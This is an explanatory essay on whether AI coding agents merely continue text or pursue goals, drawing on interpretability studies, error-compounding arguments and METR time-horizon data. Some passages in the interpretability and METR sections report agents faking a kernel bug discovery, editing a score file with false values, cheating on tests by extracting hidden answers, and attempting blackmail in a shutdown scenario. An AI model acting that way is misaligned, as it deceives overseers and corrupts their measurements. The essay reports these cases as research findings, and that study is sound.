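Alexander also claims that people are predictors on every level where models are. This claim depends on predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and adjusts its connections to predict better. He writes that neuroscience increasingly treats the theory as a key organising principle, but researchers still dispute it as a general account of the brain. One well-known puzzle is that a system built only to avoid surprise should be content in a dark, silent room. Defenders reply that evolution gave brains expectations, such as being fed, that a dark room would soon violate. This reply may work, but it makes some of the brain's predictions look much like goals. Brains also learn from rewards such as food, so prediction is at most part of how they learn.

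*Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs* compares the terms used for language models with those of predictive processing, and finds that the two only partly overlap. One difference is that people act on what they predict. Someone who expects to see a cup can turn their head to look for it. A language model cannot act on its predictions in this way during pretraining, as Sutton complained.

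Without predictive coding, Alexander could no longer claim that people and models are alike in this respect, but the comparison with evolution and the example of line breaks would still be enough to support his main point.

Some readers objected on other grounds. One accepted that people and models both predict, but pointed out that people also have motives for speaking and evaluate what they say before they say it. Another thought that impetus would remain the main difference for some time. This is partly right, since the impetus in a coding run comes from the user's request and the loop that keeps calling the model. A third said that language models have no "object model", which seems to mean a model of the things that words refer to. Someone replied that nobody can recover a person's object model from the wiring of their brain either. That reply only removes an argument against language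 models having an object model, and evidence that they have one has to come from experiments that find a representation and change it.

### Simulators and role play

An older account distinguishes the model from the characters in its text. As Astral Codex Ten's *Janus' Simulators* explains, early writers on AI safety had sorted future systems into agents, which pursue a goal on their own; genies, which carry out an order and wait for the next; and oracles, which answer questions. In *Simulators* (2022), a writer known as janus argued that models like GPT are simulators rather than any of these, and that the characters in their text are simulacra.

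The account compares the model to the laws of physics. Those laws govern every movement of a student's pen, but when the student fails an exam, we attribute the failure to the student rather than to physics. Similarly, a model might produce a chess master in one text and a beginner in another, and the skill and the wish to win would belong to the characters. A predictor with no goals of its own could therefore produce a character that pursues a goal very competently.

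On this view, a run of several hundred tool calls is a story about a programmer at work, and the harness supplies the real results of each call. The programmer is a character whose goal is to pass the tests, while the model only predicts what text comes next. The character's competence should then depend on the text so far. An agent whose record is full of mistakes should tend to keep making them, because such stories usually continue that way.

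Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, use the idea of role-play to describe chatbots without treating them as people. They compare a chatbot to an improvising actor who refines a part as the scene goes on. More strictly, the chatbot keeps open a range of characters that all fit the conversation so far. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person thinks of an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot only has to give answers that fit its earlier ones. If the user asks it to reveal the object and then regenerates the reply, it will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well.

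They mention that the chatbot could easily fix this by recording the object in a hidden note. Coding agents do much the same when they write plans and feature lists to files, which can keep them on the same course of work two hundred calls later. The role-play account suggests that an agent without such notes might well follow several different plans if someone restarted it several times from the same early point in its record.

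An agent's actions have real effects even if it is only playing a role. Shanahan and colleagues remark that someone tricked by an agent into sending money would take little comfort in knowing that it was role-playing. They also limit their account to base models, and warn that the distinction between simulator and character may start to break down after reinforcement learning. Today's coding agents usually run on models that have had a lot of reinforcement learning.

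### When "agent" earns its place

Under both accounts, people can talk about an agent's goals, at least as the goals of a character. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose work Shanahan cites in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), proposed a test for when such talk is justified. People can predict a system's behaviour from its physics, from its design, or by taking what Dennett called the intentional stance, which means assuming that the system has beliefs and goals and will do what makes sense given them. For Dennett, a system has beliefs and goals if people can reliably predict its behaviour this way. The stance works on a thermostat too, but it adds very little, because people can already predict what a thermostat will do from its simple design.

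Nobody can predict what the `page_count` agent will do from the physics of its chips. Realistically, we can predict it from what usually comes next in records like this, or by assuming it is trying to make both tests pass. These two methods mostly give the same predictions, so comparing them requires a case where they differ. Suppose the user says the bug is there for a debugging lesson, and asks the agent to tidy the comments but leave the test failing. Records of failing tests usually end with a fix, but an agent that acts on the user's goal will leave the bug alone.

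The paired questions by Li, Zhang and colleagues work in a similar way, since a small edit changes what the goal requires. The best models adjusted their answers about as reliably as people did. But the stance predicted performance on the cipher tasks poorly, because assuming that GPT-4 was trying to decode a message gave no reason to expect it to do far better when the message was a likely sentence. Treating a model as an agent therefore helps predict its behavior on some tasks, but on others its training history predicts errors that the stance misses.

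Behaviour can't settle some questions. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply for every possible conversation of a certain length. The intentional stance would work well on this machine, although it only looks up its replies. Anyone who thinks it matters how a system produces its replies has to look inside it.

### A rhyme chosen in advance

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied how a model writes rhyming couplets. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a first line ending in "grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They had expected the model to improvise, writing most of the line and looking for a rhyme only at the end.

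Individual neurons are hard to interpret because most do several unrelated things. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for parts of the network, built from 30 million "features". Only a few are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable idea. The researchers traced which features had led to "rabbit", then tested the result by changing activity in the original model.

Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model wrote a different line that led up to "habit". The planned word also affected the words before it. Its features helped produce "like", which sets up the comparison. Changing the features affected the rhyme only when the researchers did it at the line break.

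They then inserted the features for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. Inserting the "green" feature changed the second line of a poem about moonlight from "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the method missed the features or because the model doesn't always plan. They also say that their tracing method satisfactorily explained about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the published cases are ones where it worked.

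Results for other models are mixed. Ma and Rui, in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. In all three, they could read information about the coming rhyme from the activity at the line break, more strongly in larger models, but only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information when it wrote the next line. *What's the plan?*, by contrast, reports that researchers could manipulate the rhyme in many models by steering their activity. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* applies a stricter standard, under which a plan must cause both the planned word and the earlier words that prepare for it. By this standard, some models plan in simple cases, but even large ones seldom plan far ahead when they complete couplets.

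One of the simple cases shows why training by prediction might produce planning. In some models, a feature for the word "accountant" made them write "an" rather than "a" before it. If the article comes directly before the noun, its correct probability is a sum over the nouns that might follow:

$$P(\text{an}) = \sum_{w \text{ begins with a vowel sound}} P(w)$$

Suppose that the sentence will name an accountant with probability 0.6, a lawyer with 0.3 and an engineer with 0.1. The correct probability of "an" is then 0.7. A model could memorise this number for a common phrase, but in a new sentence it has to work out which jobs are likely to come up. Predicting one token well can therefore require information about a later one.

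The poems are evidence against the mechanism claim, at least for Claude 3.5 Haiku. The network represented a word before writing it, and that representation changed the words leading up to it, which takes more than tracking which words tend to follow which. But the poems aren't evidence against the training claim, since this ability would help a model predict rhyming verse, and training on prediction could therefore produce it.

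The same model's arithmetic is awkward for both sides. To add 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku estimated the size of the answer while getting the last digit from a memorised table of one-digit sums. It used the same table to predict the year in a citation of volume 36 of a journal, where the year was 1959 plus 36, so it hadn't just memorised a sentence containing the sum. When the researchers asked how it had got 95, it instead described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

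A person would probably have given the same explanation, but it didn't describe what the network had done. The explanation is a good example of continuation, but the network reached the sum through a real, if odd, calculation. The example is also evidence against Alexander's claim that prediction produces something that looks like normal thinking.

### A workspace inside Claude

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) looked for something more general than a plan for one word. In neuroscience, global workspace theory holds that many specialised brain processes work separately and that a small amount of information becomes available to all of them at once. The researchers asked whether anything in Claude plays a similar role. They took no position on whether Claude has experiences.

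A model processes each token through a series of layers, and the last layer's activity gives the probabilities of the next token. The researchers calculated how a small change in the activity *h* at an earlier layer ℓ and token *t* would affect the last layer, both at that token and at later ones, *t*′. They averaged the result over a thousand texts:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\; t' \ge t,\; \text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},\,t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,\,t}}\right]$$

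The researchers call this method the Jacobian lens. It takes the model's activity at a given moment and produces a ranked list of words that such activity tends to make the model output, either immediately or later. The averaging helps separate words the model is ready to use from words it happens to be about to output in one particular text.

When Claude completes "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers, although the word is in neither the prompt nor the answer. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" in the model's activity, the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 similar questions, swaps produced the answer that matched the new word 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The researchers also used the lens to find a planned rhyme. Replacing "fight" with "light" changed the end of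 a line from "coming fight" to "morning light", so the word before the rhyme changed too.

Another experiment used a passage in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the activity.

| Task | Original answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in that language | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
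| Say whether the passage switches language, with a French sentence added | Yes | Yes |

Gurnee and colleagues found a similar division when they suppressed the strongest lens words at every token. Ordinary text prediction stayed mostly intact, but under the heaviest suppression, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Accuracy on school maths problems held up much better when the model could write out its working.

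People who think that models only continue text can point out that continuing the Spanish passage hardly used the workspace, and that the workspace, as seen through the lens, is a collection of things the model might say. The second point is partly a product of the method, which can only find representations linked to words. But the researchers also identified the unspoken steps in a different way. The lens could account for only 10 to 15% of each representation found this way, yet swapping that part alone changed 61% of the answers, compared with 28% for swapping the rest. Their opponents can point out that the answer to a two-step question is also a next-token prediction, and that it depended on a conclusion the model never wrote down.

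The lens also provides some evidence about role play. After a base model had been trained further, the assistant's reactions, such as concern about safety, appeared in the workspace while the model was still reading the user's message. When the trained model played a character other than Claude, the workspace marked the model's replies as fictional. This suggests that one character had become the default and that the model treated others as roles, which fits the warning from Shanahan and colleagues. This evidence doesn't settle what happens in twenty questions. In a related test, the lens showed which sport Claude was about to name, but the researchers took the reading just before the name, so a model that chose at the last moment would have produced the same result.

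The lens is approximate and finds only concepts that correspond to a single token. When the researchers tried replacing one country, month, animal or number with another across 16 kinds of question, only 76 of 192 swaps gave the matching answer at normal strength. Anthropic was also studying its own models. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, wrote a commentary, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had several exchanges with one of the researchers while the work was still changing, partly in response to their questions, so the commentary is closer to a review than to an independent replication.

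### Inside an agent at work

Gurnee and colleagues also applied the lens to records of agents using tools. In one coding session, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in a kernel, the core of an operating system. When it failed to find one, it decided to insert a bug and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "panic" at the comma where the model changed its plan and "fake" at the word "add", before the model's text had mentioned anything deceptive. In another case, the agent had to improve a system's performance score and edited the score file instead. The lens showed "manipulation" as the agent typed the false values.

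These readings show what the activity contained but not whether it caused the agent's actions. A test with Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to showing a cause. In the test, an assistant with access to a company's email learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down. The model did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs. When the researchers removed words such as "fake" and "scenario" from its workspace, the share of runs in which it said the situation was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. Its assessment of the situation therefore partly controlled its behaviour.

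An assessment isn't a goal, though, and none of these experiments tracks one goal through hundreds of tool calls. In an ordinary harness, the model works out everything at call 200 from the text in its context, so a lasting goal has to be recoverable from that text. The simulator account and the evidence for planning are compatible here, because the text could preserve the goal while the network turns it into a plan for the next few steps at each call.

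### What the levels view rules out

Only part of the view that both descriptions are true can be tested. The claim that a training objective doesn't determine the method a network learns is a point of logic, so it fits any result, just as the explanation "it was in the training data" does. But evidence could contradict the claim that a particular model has a plan or a goal on a particular task.

If "spider" is the right label for a piece of activity, replacing it with "ant" should change the answer to 6. A random wrong answer would show only that the researchers had damaged something. If an agent has a goal, predictions based on that goal should be more accurate than predictions based on similar texts when the two differ. In a long run, researchers could find and replace the representation of the current goal at call 100. The next several calls should then serve the new goal, at least until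 the agent rereads the old one in its notes. If the replacement changed only how the agent described its work, that representation would not have been guiding the run.

Ma and Rui's experiment shows how such a claim can fail. Their test of whether models used the information in their activity at the line break supported rhyme planning only in Gemma-3-27B. Reading out that activity without running the test would have led to the conclusion that all three families of models plan their rhymes.

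## Whether errors add up over long chains of steps

A model that plans a rhyme has to stay on course for about ten words, but an agent may have to do so over several hundred tool calls, and one bad call can ruin the job. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, has argued since 2023 that models which generate text token by token are bound to go wrong if they continue for long enough. The Hacker News commenter who wanted to retire the label "continuation predictor" cited runs of hundreds of calls as evidence, so it matters whether LeCun's argument applies to them.

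### LeCun's formula

LeCun pictures the correct answers to a prompt as a tree in which each token chooses a branch. If *e* is the probability that any given token leaves the tree, an answer of *n* tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar* quotes this formula from LeCun's slides. In posts reproduced on the Japanese notes page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る*, he added that better training can make *e* smaller but can't eliminate the problem. He thought the solution was to build models that don't generate text this way.

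For agents, steps such as tool calls are a more natural unit to count than tokens. If each step is correct with probability *p*, the chance of *n* correct steps in a row is *p* to the power *n*.

| Success per step | Steps at which the odds are even | Chance of 300 steps without an error |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 74% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 97% |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) draw an optimistic conclusion from the same arithmetic in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. Raising accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% turns an agent that nearly always fails a 300-step task into one that usually succeeds, even though the improvement looks negligible on a test of single steps.

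The formula assumes that the risk of an error is the same at every step, whatever happened before, and that no error can be undone. LeCun's slide mentions the assumption of independence, and he called it a strong assumption in a 2024 interview with Lex Fridman, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). If the risk varies, the chance of success is the product of the chances at each step, which need not shrink to zero. For example, if the risk at step *t* is 1% divided by *t*², about 98% of runs never go wrong, however long they are, though few real jobs become safer that quickly.

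Recovery probably matters more. The `page_count` agent made a wrong edit at step 3 and still finished the job. If an agent catches and undoes a share *c* of its errors before they do any harm, its effective error rate is

$$(1-p)(1-c)$$

If an agent gets 99% of its steps right and corrects nine in ten of its errors, it leaves an uncorrected error in 0.1% of steps, the same as an agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right and corrects none. Its chance of having made no uncorrected error then falls to about 50% after 693 steps instead of 69, not counting the steps it spends on repairs.

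An agent can also recover some time after a mistake. Suppose that at each step, an agent that is on course has a 1% chance of going wrong, and one that is off course has a 20% chance of getting back. The share of runs on course then settles at 0.20 / (0.20 + 0.01), or about 95%, however long the runs continue. Only errors that nobody can undo, such as deleting the only copy of a file, still accumulate as LeCun's formula predicts.

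LeCun could reply that an agent that makes a repairable error has not left the tree. But if the tree includes texts that make a mistake and correct it, *e* may be extremely small, and the formula no longer gives a reason to expect failure within a few hundred calls. *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* points to written reasoning, where a model can revise a wrong answer, so the probability of error can fall as well as rise. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra but holds that experiments should test the assumptions, at least for systems in which something checks the model's output.

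### Adding up a list of numbers

Sinha and colleagues measured error rates with a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt lists five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. Since the model is given each word to look up and every number it needs, a failure means that it did not carry out steps it had been told to take.

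Seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, were first tested without any reasoning before they answered. Five of them got the first step right almost every time. But even the best model, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% would have taken 69 turns to reach that point. The larger models lasted longer than the smaller ones, although most of the seven had done equally well on the first step.

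The models also became less accurate as the runs went on, contrary to the assumption of a constant risk of error. To find out why, the researchers rewrote the earlier part of the record so that a chosen share of the totals was wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even when the record was fully correct, so length alone reduced accuracy somewhat. It fell further as the researchers inserted more errors, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the record was correct, but they too got worse when it contained errors.

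The simulator account predicts self-conditioning, and Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models are producing the most likely completion of their context. But self-conditioning can't explain why error-free runs are so short, because the record contains no earlier mistakes when the first one occurs. Self-conditioning matters for jobs in which an agent can recover from mistakes, because it makes recovery less likely.

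Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers offer two possible explanations. Training by reward may have made the models aim for success instead of continuing their context, which is close to the policy view. Or the models may have made little use of the record. Their earlier reasoning was no longer in the context, and their new reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. In models that don't reason, removing the earlier history also reduced self-conditioning, and a harness can remove that history without changing the model.

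Reasoning also greatly increased how many numbers a model could add up in a single reply. Without it, even the very large models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not handle more than six words. The table shows the longest list each of four reasoning models could add up with at least 80% accuracy, and the error rate each result would imply under LeCun's formula.

| Model | Steps in one reply | Implied error rate |
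|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,750 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

These models generate text token by token, as LeCun's argument requires, yet GPT-5 completed over two thousand steps. The formula allows chains of any length if *e* is small enough, so this result is consistent with it, but the result makes the formula less useful as a reason to expect failure. The task is much simpler than an agent's work, where a tool call usually has many alternatives and the best one may depend on the plan. However, Sinha and colleagues also found self-conditioning in more realistic tests, including a simulated online shop.

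### A million steps without an error

A model that made one error every 9,750 steps would make about a hundred errors in a million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson et al., 2025) describes a system that made none. The task was the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves.

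The system breaks the puzzle into single moves and gives each one to separate sessions of a model, which vote until one answer is *k* votes ahead of the others. The system discards any reply with general warning signs instead of counting it as a vote.

If each vote is right with probability *p*, and all the wrong votes go to the same answer, the wrong answer wins with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^k}$$

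For a model that is right 99% of the time, a lead of three votes reduces the error rate to about one in 970,000 moves, which gives a 34% chance of solving the whole puzzle. A lead of four reduces it to one in 96 million and raises the chance to 99%, but takes about four calls per move. The 99% accuracy is an illustration, not the measured accuracy of Meyerson and colleagues' model. The calculation also assumes that the votes are independent, and if most sessions shared the same misunderstanding, the wrong answer would win.

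Sinha and colleagues found that voting gave only marginal gains, but they voted on the final total after many steps. If most replies contain a mistake, the replies seldom agree on the right total. Voting after every step works because most sessions get a single step right. Using separate sessions also prevents self-conditioning by keeping earlier mistakes out of the context.

The Towers of Hanoi suits this method unusually well. A known procedure gives the one correct move in any position, so a session doesn't need the earlier moves. The answers are short enough to compare exactly, and the division of work is set in advance. In a large software project, deciding how to divide the work is part of the job. Two good edits may also differ in almost every line, so the system can't just count identical answers. And voting doesn't help when all the sessions lack the same fact about what the user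 wants. The million-step run shows that a harness can make an unreliable model extremely reliable at steps that someone has already specified, but not that an agent could work out those steps itself.

### Longer tasks for agents

Most agent tasks don't come with such a plan. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (*Beyond pass@1*, 2026) gave ten open-weight models 396 tasks in software, web research and document processing, and sorted the tasks by how long they would take a person. Each model attempted each task three times in each of two harnesses. The table shows success rates in ReAct, the simpler harness.

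| | Up to 5 minutes | 5–30 minutes | 30–120 minutes | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 92.9% | 92.9% | 84.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 75.8% | 47.5% | 22.2% | 34.3% |
| Average of ten models | 76.3% | 59.8% | 50.5% | 52.1% |

Khanal and colleagues conclude that success falls faster than LeCun's formula predicts. They treat the 30–120 minute tasks as four times as long as the shortest ones, so by the formula Qwen3 30B's success rate should have fallen from 75.8% to 0.758⁴, or 33%, but it fell to 22.2%. They infer that errors cluster because a confused agent tends to stay confused.

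Their own results don't support this as a general conclusion. Eight of the ten models did better on those tasks than the formula predicts. It predicts that one Mistral model would drop to about 30%, but the model scored 62.6%. The factor of four is also too low, since even a 30-minute task is six times as long as a 5-minute one, and a higher factor would lower the predictions further. The average then rises slightly on the longest tasks, which suggests that the groups differ in more than length.

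Human time is also a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. This fits the idea that errors accumulate with the number of calls, but GLM-4.5 Air's early failures fit it less well. The share of its runs that ended before it finished the first part of a task rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. Those runs failed too early for many errors to have built up, so the long tasks were probably harder from the start.

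The other harness added a memory scaffold, a notepad that the agent could write in and whose contents were copied into every prompt. On tasks of more than 30 minutes, it helped none of the ten models. Six did worse, and Kimi K2.5 lost the most, 0.14 points out of 1. Khanal and colleagues attribute the losses to the extra calls and the space that the notes took up. But the harness stopped each run after at most 70 steps, so the agents seldom needed notes to replace lost history. The result is a reason not to add a notepad to short runs, but it is much weaker evidence about the handoff notes that agents use when a job no longer fits in the context window.

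The researchers also reported that two of the strongest models had the highest rates of "meltdowns" on the longest tasks, at 19% of runs for DeepSeek V3 and 13% for MiniMax M2.5. They detected meltdowns from the variety of tools in a window of five calls, and classed a window as disorganised if it contained at least four different tools. An agent that listed a folder, read a file, edited it and ran a test would meet that threshold, while one that repeated the same useless call would not. The high rates therefore may not mean that the strongest agents lose track of their tasks more often.

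### METR's time horizons

The best-known measurements of long tasks are METR's time horizons. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers time skilled people on each task, run an agent on it six times, and fit a curve that relates success to the human time *t*:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^\beta}$$

Here *h* is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls. The agent is usually several times faster than a person, so a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean it can work alone for 12 hours. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can score them.

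Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They attributed the growth partly to models' greater reliability and better ability to adapt to mistakes. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

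A success rate of 50% is too low for most practical purposes. Marcus objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a graph of 50% success doesn't address reliability at all. On METR's curve, the 80% horizon is $4^{-1/\beta}$ times the 50% horizon. If β is 1, an agent with a 12-hour horizon at 50% has a 3-hour horizon at 80%, and a lower β widens the gap. METR says the two horizons have grown at very similar rates. It does not report a 99% horizon because that would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

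A 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and the agent's odds can be much better or worse on a particular task. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had a 50% chance of success, all six runs of a task would have the same result only about 3% of the time. Much of what looks like chance on METR's curve therefore comes from differences between tasks, not from errors that occur in some runs but not others.

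Horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable because the tests contained too few tasks of that length. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests* reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks were meant to take 16 hours or more. METR estimated that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was "at least" 16 hours. Even for Opus 4.6, the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks and METR had little evidence for an upper limit.

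GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon is also unreliable, but because the model cheated in METR's (2026) tests more often than any other public model METR had tested in ReAct. In one task it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. Its horizon is either 11.3 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR counts the cheating, and METR doesn't consider either figure a sound measure of ability. METR also thinks the prompts in the harness can affect how often a model cheats.

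METR updated its measurements on 20 November 2026 in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adding much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did much worse on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful.

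Horizons also seem much shorter on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues from data like these that METR's chart badly overstates what agents can do in practice. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because OpenAI's tasks depend on the company's own systems and METR's are self-contained. OpenAI's agents also did much better at some kinds of work than others, succeeding on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run and serve models.

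Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, quotes METR acknowledging that few of its original tasks were punishing. When a mistake has minor consequences, an agent can try again, and its success rate falls more slowly than LeCun's formula predicts. The formula may be more accurate for work where a mistake reaches a customer or destroys data.

### Whether agents have a half-life

The philosopher Toby Ord applied LeCun's formula to METR's data, with minutes of human work in place of tokens. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), he proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute's worth of work. Success then falls like the activity of a radioactive material:

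$$P(\text{success}) = 2^{-t/h}$$

The 50% horizon *h* is the agent's half-life. Ord reasoned that a longer task contains more steps, and a failure at any step could end the attempt. On this model, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, and the 99% horizon about one seventieth.

The model described the 2025 data well, but later fits favoured a failure rate that falls with length. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, describes work by Hamilton that used the more general curve

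$$P(\text{success}) = e^{-(t/s)^\kappa}$$

where *s* sets the scale. The failure rate is constant if κ is 1 and falls if κ is lower. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then gave up the constant rate and concluded that agents' failure rates "systematically decline as the task goes on". The difference is considerable for an agent with a 12-hour horizon:

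| | Constant rate | Falling rate (κ = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
| 99% horizon | 10 minutes | 37 seconds |
| 80% horizon | 3.9 hours | 1.8 hours |
| Success on 48-hour tasks | 6% | 20% |

A failure rate that falls over the course of a task helps people who can make many attempts at a very long task, but hurts those who need near-certain success on a short one.

However, Zhao shows that we can't infer from the curve how the failure rate changes within a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 1 hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the rest, with a constant failure rate within each task. Its average success is 73% on 1-hour tasks and 45% on 4-hour tasks. A single constant rate that gave 73% at 1 hour would give only 28% at 4 hours. The rate seems to fall because almost all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier tasks, those with the 16-hour half-life.

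Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. If the failure rate is constant, two successful runs at a 1-hour task are as likely as one successful run at a comparable 2-hour task. Similarly, the horizon at which four runs all succeed should be a quarter of the horizon for a single run. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data by Merlet Echavarría, which found that the four-run horizon was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. Under Zhao's assumptions, this means that the failure rate rises as a task goes on, the opposite of what Ord concluded in 2026.

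Zhao qualifies this result. In METR's original tasks, the evidence for five leading models pointed to a rising rate, but in the later set the answer depended on how METR obtained the human times. Runs may also agree because human time is a loose measure of how hard a task is for an agent. Ord's half-life therefore reasonably summarizes how success falls with task length in the early data, but the time-horizon data don't show whether errors accumulate at a constant rate within a run.

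### What would separate the views

The continuation view predicts that mistakes in an agent's record will lead to more mistakes, even after training by reward. Sinha and colleagues' results fit the prediction for models that answer directly but not for those that reason first. The policy view predicts that reward-trained models will recover more often than their base models. Zhu and colleagues found this when they inserted wrong actions into an agent's record, although their models were small. People who credit the harness would expect the same model to last much longer when ordinary software divides the work and removes old mistakes from the context, as in the million-step run. The levels view doesn't imply anything about how long an agent will last, because training by prediction could produce either a fragile method or a robust one.

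To separate these predictions, researchers could give agents the same kind of job at several lengths, such as converting 10, 40 or 160 similar files from one programming language to another. By scoring every step and running each job many times, they could measure how often an agent errs when it has made no earlier mistakes, how often it errs after making one, and how often it recovers. LeCun's formula holds only if the first rate is constant and the last is zero.

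The researchers could then change one thing at a time. If a base model and its reward-trained version recovered equally often in the same plain harness, the policy view would lose much of its support. If both versions rarely recovered in one long session but almost always finished when each file had a fresh session, the harness would explain most of the long run's success. Reasoning models would need a further test, in which their earlier reasoning stays in the context along with the inserted mistakes. If their accuracy then fell as it does in models that answer directly, their apparent resistance to self-conditioning would have come from the harness removing their earlier reasoning, not from training by reward.

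## Whether agents correct their own mistakes

How often an agent recovers from mistakes doesn't show how much of the work the model did. Recovery has four parts: noticing that something is wrong, finding the cause, choosing a repair, and confirming that it worked. In the `page_count` chain, the test program did two of these.

| Part | What happened | What supplied it |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Nine items gave four pages instead of three | The test program, once the model had called it |
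| Locating | Adding one is wrong when the items fill the pages exactly | The model, with a hint from which test had failed |
| Choosing a repair | A new formula that rounds up | The model |
| Confirming | Both tests passed | The test program, again after a call from the model |

Other kinds of external feedback help with different parts of correcting a mistake. A compiler error usually includes a line number, which helps the agent locate the mistake as well as notice it, while a user's complaint that the last page is missing only helps the agent notice it.

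A recovery needs all four parts, so their chances multiply. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that an agent without tests notices 30% of its mistakes, finds the cause of 80% of those, chooses the right repair 80% of the time and confirms it correctly 90% of the time. It then recovers from about 17% of its mistakes. With tests that detect every mistake and correctly confirm every repair, the same model recovers from 64%.

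In intrinsic self-correction, the model does all four parts without outside information. Coding agents seldom have to work this way for long, but they do whenever no test covers the mistake. Intrinsic self-correction is better evidence about the model itself than correction that uses outside information.

### Reviewing an answer without help

Models did poorly in early experiments on intrinsic self-correction. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review the answer, and answer again based on the review, which usually lowered accuracy.

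| | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
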